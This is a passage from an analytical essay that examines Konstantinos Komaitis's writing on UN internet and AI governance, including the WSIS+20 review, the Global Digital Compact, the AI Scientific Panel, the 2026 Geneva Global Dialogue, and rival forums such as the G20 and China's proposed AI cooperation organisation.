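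The other reading is that the result looks safe only because people fought for it. Miloshevic writes in *How Global Digital Cooperation Entered Its Implementation Phase* that the outcome could have been different without the technical community and other non-governmental groups. She works with the RIPE NCC, which distributes internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East. *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF*, a post by Komaitis's former employer, the Internet Society, likewise calls the organisation's year of advocacy successful. Both organisations lobbied during the review and have an interest in believing that their lobbying worked. Miloshevic also writes that the Compact "did not replace WSIS, but refreshed it", which makes the original danger sound smaller.

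The August draft doesn't settle the question, because it came after the June and July consultations. Komaitis was one of 66 speakers at the July session, 32 of them from civil society. Digital Watch found broad agreement there on a permanent, funded IGF. The diplomats may have listened to the speakers, or seen that important governments already agreed. Even if the pressure worked, Komaitis's share would be very hard to identify.

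The opponents' divisions may explain as much as either reading. In October 2024 Komaitis expected China and a closely coordinated G77 to bring "a strong hand" to the review. Payne and McDonald describe a G77 that pushed for deeper reform but struggled to get results because its members disagreed so much. On finance, one of its main concerns, it got an internal UN task force to study the gaps. The United States and Russia often objected to similar paragraphs, and both dissociated themselves from parts of the final text. Payne and McDonald still call the outcome on internet governance a "defensive success", since states resisted efforts to centralise authority in purely intergovernmental structures. Because such efforts did take place, Komaitis's fear of more state control had a better basis than his fear for the IGF's existence.

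Comparing the successive drafts could help separate these explanations. The diplomats published an outline, the Elements Paper, in June 2025, followed by the August draft and several revisions. The UN General Assembly text was in its fourth revision by 13 December, four days before adoption. If the June outline already made the IGF permanent, the July speeches can't have been the reason for that provision. If a later draft placed the Compact's office above the WSIS bodies, or gave governments a closed chamber in the IGF, and the next draft removed that provision, the threat was serious.

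Researchers can't tell from the drafts alone why a clause changed. They would need to match each deletion to the delegations that asked for it, then find out whether those delegations had held the same view before anyone lobbied them. They could start with Global Partners Digital's January 2026 review of national positions. If a government switched sides after meeting its own engineers or civil society groups, that would be good evidence for the pressure reading. If most governments repeated what they had said at the ten-year review in 2015, his fears were probably exaggerated.

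## What does Komaitis say about the UN's AI bodies?

Komaitis has been friendlier to the UN's work on AI than to the Compact. He first wrote about it on 1 November 2023, six days after the Secretary-General convened the Advisory Body. In *Why Internet Governance Must Inform AI Governance* (2023), he described a crowded field in which the G7, the G20, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the BRICS countries and several UN agencies all had AI projects, some of them running in isolation. He drew three lessons from the internet:

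1. No single group knows enough to govern a complex technology, so governments, companies and others need places to share knowledge and correct mistakes.
2. Developing countries have to take part from the start.
3. Civil society needs a seat, because it reminds states of their human rights obligations and companies of their users' freedoms.

He asked the Advisory Body to coordinate closely with ITU and UNESCO, but didn't mention the IGF.

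His own history of the internet fits poorly with the lesson about developing countries. He writes that WSIS included them and tied technology to development goals, but a digital divide opened anyway. Two years later, he said more clearly that inclusion was not enough. In *Shaping the Road to the AI Impact Summit in India*, Komaitis and Hickok (2025) reported on a Geneva workshop that their organisations had convened, and wrote that countries without computing power, research funding or technical infrastructure can't steer AI governance toward their own priorities, even when they take part in the discussions.

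Komaitis does not appear to have published an opinion on the Advisory Body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, so it is unclear which of its seven recommendations he supports.

### The letter he signed in 2025

His views on the design of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue are better documented, though the source is a joint letter. On 4 April 2025, he, two other individuals and seven civil society organisations wrote to the diplomats from Costa Rica and Spain who ran the negotiations. The letter, ARTICLE 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025), responded to the first draft of the resolution.

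In that draft, the Panel had two parts: a committee of experts and an advisory committee elected by the General Assembly. The signatories feared that the elected committee could "mediate or neutralise" what the experts found. They asked for safeguards against both state dominance and corporate capture. They wanted the Dialogue to feed into the IGF and did not want governments to use it to negotiate new rules for AI. They also objected to holding the first Dialogue in New York that September and suggested Geneva instead, because of the risks that activists from developing countries would face in New York.

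They got much of this. The final Panel has no committee of governments above it. By the fourth revision of the text, which the United Nations (2025) published in July, negotiators had turned the September event into an informal launch and moved the first full Dialogue to Geneva in 2026. The Dialogue's only formal output would be a summary by the co-chairs.

The IGF request failed, and the ban on negotiated outcomes may last only one year, since governments are to agree "common understandings" at the 2027 meeting. Little credit for the successes can go to the letter, because richer countries also opposed a government channel into the Panel, for their own reasons.

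### What he expected of Geneva

Komaitis's hopes for the Dialogue rose and then fell within a few months. In December 2025 he was arguing for more cooperation among governments. In the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*, he praised the declaration that G20 leaders had adopted in Johannesburg while the United States stayed away. He called it a diplomatic triumph for the Global South and described India, Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia as its co-authors rather than recipients of a Chinese vision. He had been less generous to developing countries in 2024, when he described China and the G77 as mostly taking the same position.

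The praise is also surprising because Komaitis is a critic of multilateral rule-making, and governments wrote the Johannesburg declaration. One likely reason is that AI has no equivalent of the IETF or ICANN for governments to displace.

Komaitis warned that the United States risked becoming a "rule-taker" if others set the norms first, but so far this has not happened. In September 2026, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*, every G20 member backed a US-led set of principles that favoured innovation, existing regulators and rules aimed at demonstrated harms. Komaitis had urged the United States to use its year as G20 host to re-engage, and it did, on terms close to its own policy. He was right that the forum mattered, though arriving late doesn't seem to have hurt the United States much.

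In his March 2026 essay for DFRLab, written after the AI summit in New Delhi, Komaitis set the Global Dialogue five tasks. He wanted participants to turn broad principles into shared norms with measurable indicators, and to address whether those norms would be voluntary, binding or a mixture. He also asked for more civil society and labour voices, for attention to risks sidestepped in Delhi, such as deepfakes and the environmental cost of large models, and for a process open to every country. He found it striking that the Delhi declaration, backed by 89 countries and organisations, did not mention the Panel or the Dialogue.

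Komaitis thought the UN platform could propose safety frameworks and data standards that would "bind (or at least guide)" national regulators, but the Panel may not prescribe policy and the Dialogue can't regulate. His hope for binding norms also fits badly with the 2025 letter, whose signatories had opposed negotiated outcomes. He could reply that they objected to governments negotiating alone, but the UN has no procedure for civil society to help adopt a binding norm at the Dialogue.

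By 30 June he expected much less. In *The Three Temptations Facing the UN's First Global AI Dialogue in Geneva* (2026), he compared the meeting to the 1985 summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, who settled little in Geneva but showed that rivals could talk before they trusted each other. He asked delegates to resist three temptations:

- **Avoiding security.** Governments now treat advanced models, chips and data centres as instruments of national power. If delegates ignored this, the important conversations would happen elsewhere. His example was a US export control directive that, he wrote, had forced Anthropic to take its Mythos and Fable models offline worldwide.
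- **Talking only about security.** Cooperation would then shrink to bargaining between blocs, and countries would lose the chance to keep their different rules compatible.
- **Treating the Global South as contested ground.** Many developing countries have questions of their own, such as where their computing power will come from and whether models will handle their languages.

Komaitis wrote that nobody should expect the Dialogue to produce consensus, which "was never its purpose". In his view, it would succeed if governments remained willing to engage with one another on AI.

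### His verdict, and his own test

Komaitis published his assessment on 15 July, nine days after the meeting opened. His main complaint was that governments agree that AI needs governing but not on the purpose. He argued that the internet's designers had a "North Star" in interoperability, the principle that networks must be able to connect whatever their location, owner or politics. Institutions grew up around that principle even while democracies and autocracies fought over censorship and privacy. But governments can't agree whether AI is an engine of growth, a scientific tool, a weapon or a commercial platform.

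He made three further criticisms. The United States and China were "technically in the room" but reluctant to commit to anything collective. The UN confused consultation with collaboration, treating companies, open-source developers and civil society as guests when they should be "co-governors". Delegates gave too little attention to corporate monopolies, job losses, mass surveillance and military uses. He still called the meeting "far from a failure", because such a divided group of countries had met at all.

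The Geneva meeting passed the attendance test Komaitis set in June. More than 60 ministers and 1,000 stakeholder organisations took part, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. That test was easy, since diplomats go to most UN meetings and attendance commits them to nothing. Delegates did worse at resisting the temptations he had identified. By his account, they avoided security and politely acknowledged the concerns of developing countries without connecting them to the main debate. His main complaint in July was that the meeting lacked a shared purpose, a standard he had more or less waived two weeks earlier.

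Komaitis includes military AI in his list of neglected subjects and says the Dialogue "self-censored", but states had excluded military AI from its remit in August 2025. Delegates who avoided the subject were following the rules. His criticism applies instead to the governments that negotiated the resolution.

### Were the United States and China equally unwilling?

Komaitis groups the two powers together, but the evidence shows that their positions differ. His word "reluctance" is too mild for the United States, which has rejected global AI governance outright. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes its opposition to any multilateral AI governance at a Security Council debate in September 2025, the day before the Dialogue's launch. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to two, according to Digital Watch's *UN General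 Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States cast one of the two votes against, Wolfgang Kleinwächter reports in CircleID's *Internet, Artificial Intelligence and the UN*. Later that month the White House's science adviser said in Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

China says it supports the UN process. Its ambassador in Geneva told the Dialogue that countries should uphold the UN as the "main channel" and concentrate on building capacity, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). In the same speech, he promoted China's own AI conference. On 16 July, the day after Komaitis's essay appeared, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI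 empire for the global south* (2026).

Komaitis had written that leadership means investing political capital in common institutions. China is doing that, but in an institution it will host. He had also warned that disputes avoided at the UN would move to smaller forums with less public accountability. China had been promoting the organisation since July 2025, so timid speeches in Geneva can't have caused the Shanghai signing, although it came soon after his warning and seems to confirm it.

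### Did the internet have a North Star?

Komaitis is right to credit the internet's architects with the principle of interoperability, but it is harder to credit governments with it. In 2003 they could not agree on who should run the internet. Kleinwächter, who sat on the working group that the UN then set up, recalls that the world was debating "internet governance" before anybody clearly knew what it meant. The definition that states adopted in Tunis covers who takes part and what they develop together, but it doesn't make interoperability the goal.

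States did agree in 2003 on a "people-centred, inclusive and development-oriented" information society. Twenty-three years later, the UN describes its vision for AI governance in almost the same words, as "inclusive, human-centric, and development-oriented". States managed to create the IGF with a common purpose that vague, so a vague purpose need not stop them from building something for AI.

Network operators had a strong practical incentive to adopt common internet standards, whatever their governments thought of each other, because a network that can't exchange traffic with others is of little use. But an AI model works well without connecting to its rivals. If the need to connect was the main reason operators cooperated, diplomats can't recreate that incentive for AI by agreeing on a goal.

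Charles Mok, a Stanford researcher who serves on ICANN's nominating committee, doubts that anyone could repeat the internet's beginnings. He attributes them to the right time, place and people in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* The network was just becoming commercial, the US government wanted someone else to administer it, and the engineers had spent years arguing on open mailing lists about how to run it. Domain names also had to be unique, which allowed ICANN to collect fees and pay for open participation. He writes that people then wanted "one world, one Internet", but that nobody sane wants one world with one AI. He says most governments prefer a choice of systems and consider AI sovereignty good.

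Kleinwächter is more optimistic. He thinks shared participation, openness and attention to both technical and political questions carry over from the internet to AI. But he also thinks the risks of AI are greater and more political, and that AI systems can act with far more autonomy. So AI needs rules much more than the internet did. Governments could safely leave the internet's daily operations to engineers. This is a problem for Komaitis's division of labour between engineers, companies and governments, because the more AI governance consists of binding safety rules, the less of it can be divided that way.

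### Should AI companies be co-governors?

Komaitis argues that AI is "even more distributed" than the internet, because companies, universities, open-source developers and civil society all hold part of the knowledge. In the same passage, he notes that a handful of companies own much of the computing infrastructure. This makes "co-governors" a risky word, because the power to build the largest systems is concentrated even if knowledge about AI is widely spread.

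At the IETF, a company's engineers argue in public for a standard that other companies can ignore. A rule on reporting AI accidents would be different, because the developers would be helping to write an obligation on themselves and would know far more about the subject than the other participants. Mok thinks AI governance already starts with heavy "corporate capture". He still wants power shared, but away from both large companies and large governments.

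The letter Komaitis signed in 2025 called for concrete safeguards against capture. In July 2026 he proposed none, and he didn't say which decisions companies should share in. The Panel's disclosure of interests and limit of two members per employer offer a partial model. Companies could also give evidence and comment on drafts without a say in the final decision, though that would be close to the consultation he finds inadequate.

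Komaitis quotes Elonnai Hickok in support. She is managing director of the Global Network Initiative, a coalition whose members include technology companies. Hickok says the lack of shared objectives has weakened AI governance, and she recommends MAP-AI, a project the coalition co-leads. Komaitis sits on the coalition's board, and he and Hickok had written up a MAP-AI workshop together seven months earlier. These ties don't make her wrong, but her agreement adds little independent support because she is a close colleague.

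He also quotes Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS, a human rights organisation, who complains that some major AI developers were absent from the Dialogue and from any conversation about her organisation's priorities. Offering companies more power might persuade them to take part, but it might equally reward them for staying away.

### How others judged the meeting

Outside accounts mostly support Komaitis on consultation. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions called the Dialogue an important start but found few opportunities to engage directly with governments. They also said women and Indigenous peoples had too little representation. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* rates the Dialogue only "partly open" to civil society.

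Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, give the organisers more credit. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, asked participants how to structure the Dialogue and whether it added anything to existing forums. More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group. But Aneja and Gupta, who work at the research organisation Digital Futures Lab, say it is unclear how much this will influence the process. Their article appeared on the Global Network Initiative's website, and MAP-AI was one of the five coalitions behind the civil society report, so neither source is fully independent of Komaitis's circle.

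His claim that developing countries' concerns stayed off the main stage is harder to defend. Closing gaps in access and capacity was one of the Dialogue's four themes. The co-chairs' summary listed unequal computing power, data and skills among four areas of emerging agreement, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Aneja and Gupta have nearly the opposite complaint. They think the UN put access first and assumed that more AI is good for poor countries, without asking who profits or whether the technology helps development.

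They agree with him that war and domestic surveillance were largely missing. They are more exact than he is about corporate power, saying that participants and the Panel raised the problem but seldom identified who was responsible. ITU reports that Guterres named the concentration of AI power as one of his main takeaways from the Panel's report.

*Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three legal scholars, offers better evidence for Komaitis's central complaint than he does. Komaitis had heard speakers invoke human rights repeatedly and suspected that they disagreed underneath. The paper compares the statements that governments submitted, which show the disagreement clearly. The EU, Australia and Uruguay based their positions on international human rights law. The G77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom at all, and neither did Turkey or Japan.

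The same scholars suggest universal access to AI as a common purpose, with each country able to set conditions on it, because the theme recurred throughout the statements and suits the UN's development work. Anyone who shares Aneja and Gupta's doubts about access will want those conditions settled first.

*Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (Chatham House, 2026) proposes a more technical aim, based on a suggestion by Costa Rica. By 2027, countries would agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible ways of reporting incidents, while keeping their own laws. Komaitis wanted something close to this in June, when he wrote that different national rules should remain compatible. In July he used interoperability only as a lesson from the past and missed the chance to propose it for AI regulation. It would be a modest North Star, and Chatham House admits it wouldn't restrain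 the United States or China, but governments could start on it without first agreeing what AI is for.

### Since July

The co-chairs published their 18-page summary on 8 September, and protecting children from AI-related harm stood out among its themes. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the UN's legitimacy comes from including every country, which also makes agreement on substance harder. The civil society coalitions want the next co-chairs to attend the IGF in Nairobi this December and use it to prepare the 2027 agenda. This would give the IGF some of the role that Komaitis and his co-signatories requested in 2025, without changing the resolution.

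Komaitis does not appear to have written about the UN's AI bodies since his July essay. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked states to establish a multilateral framework for managing AI risks by the following year, with independent and credible oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

Neither existing body could provide that oversight under its present mandate, so states would have to expand one or create another. The United States is moving in a different direction. In September, technology executives convened by President Trump signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation. Guterres's term also ends on 31 December 2026, which leaves the proposal to his successor. Chatham House notes that a new Secretary-General could not single-handedly abolish the Dialogue, because the General Assembly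 created it, but could make it a lower priority.
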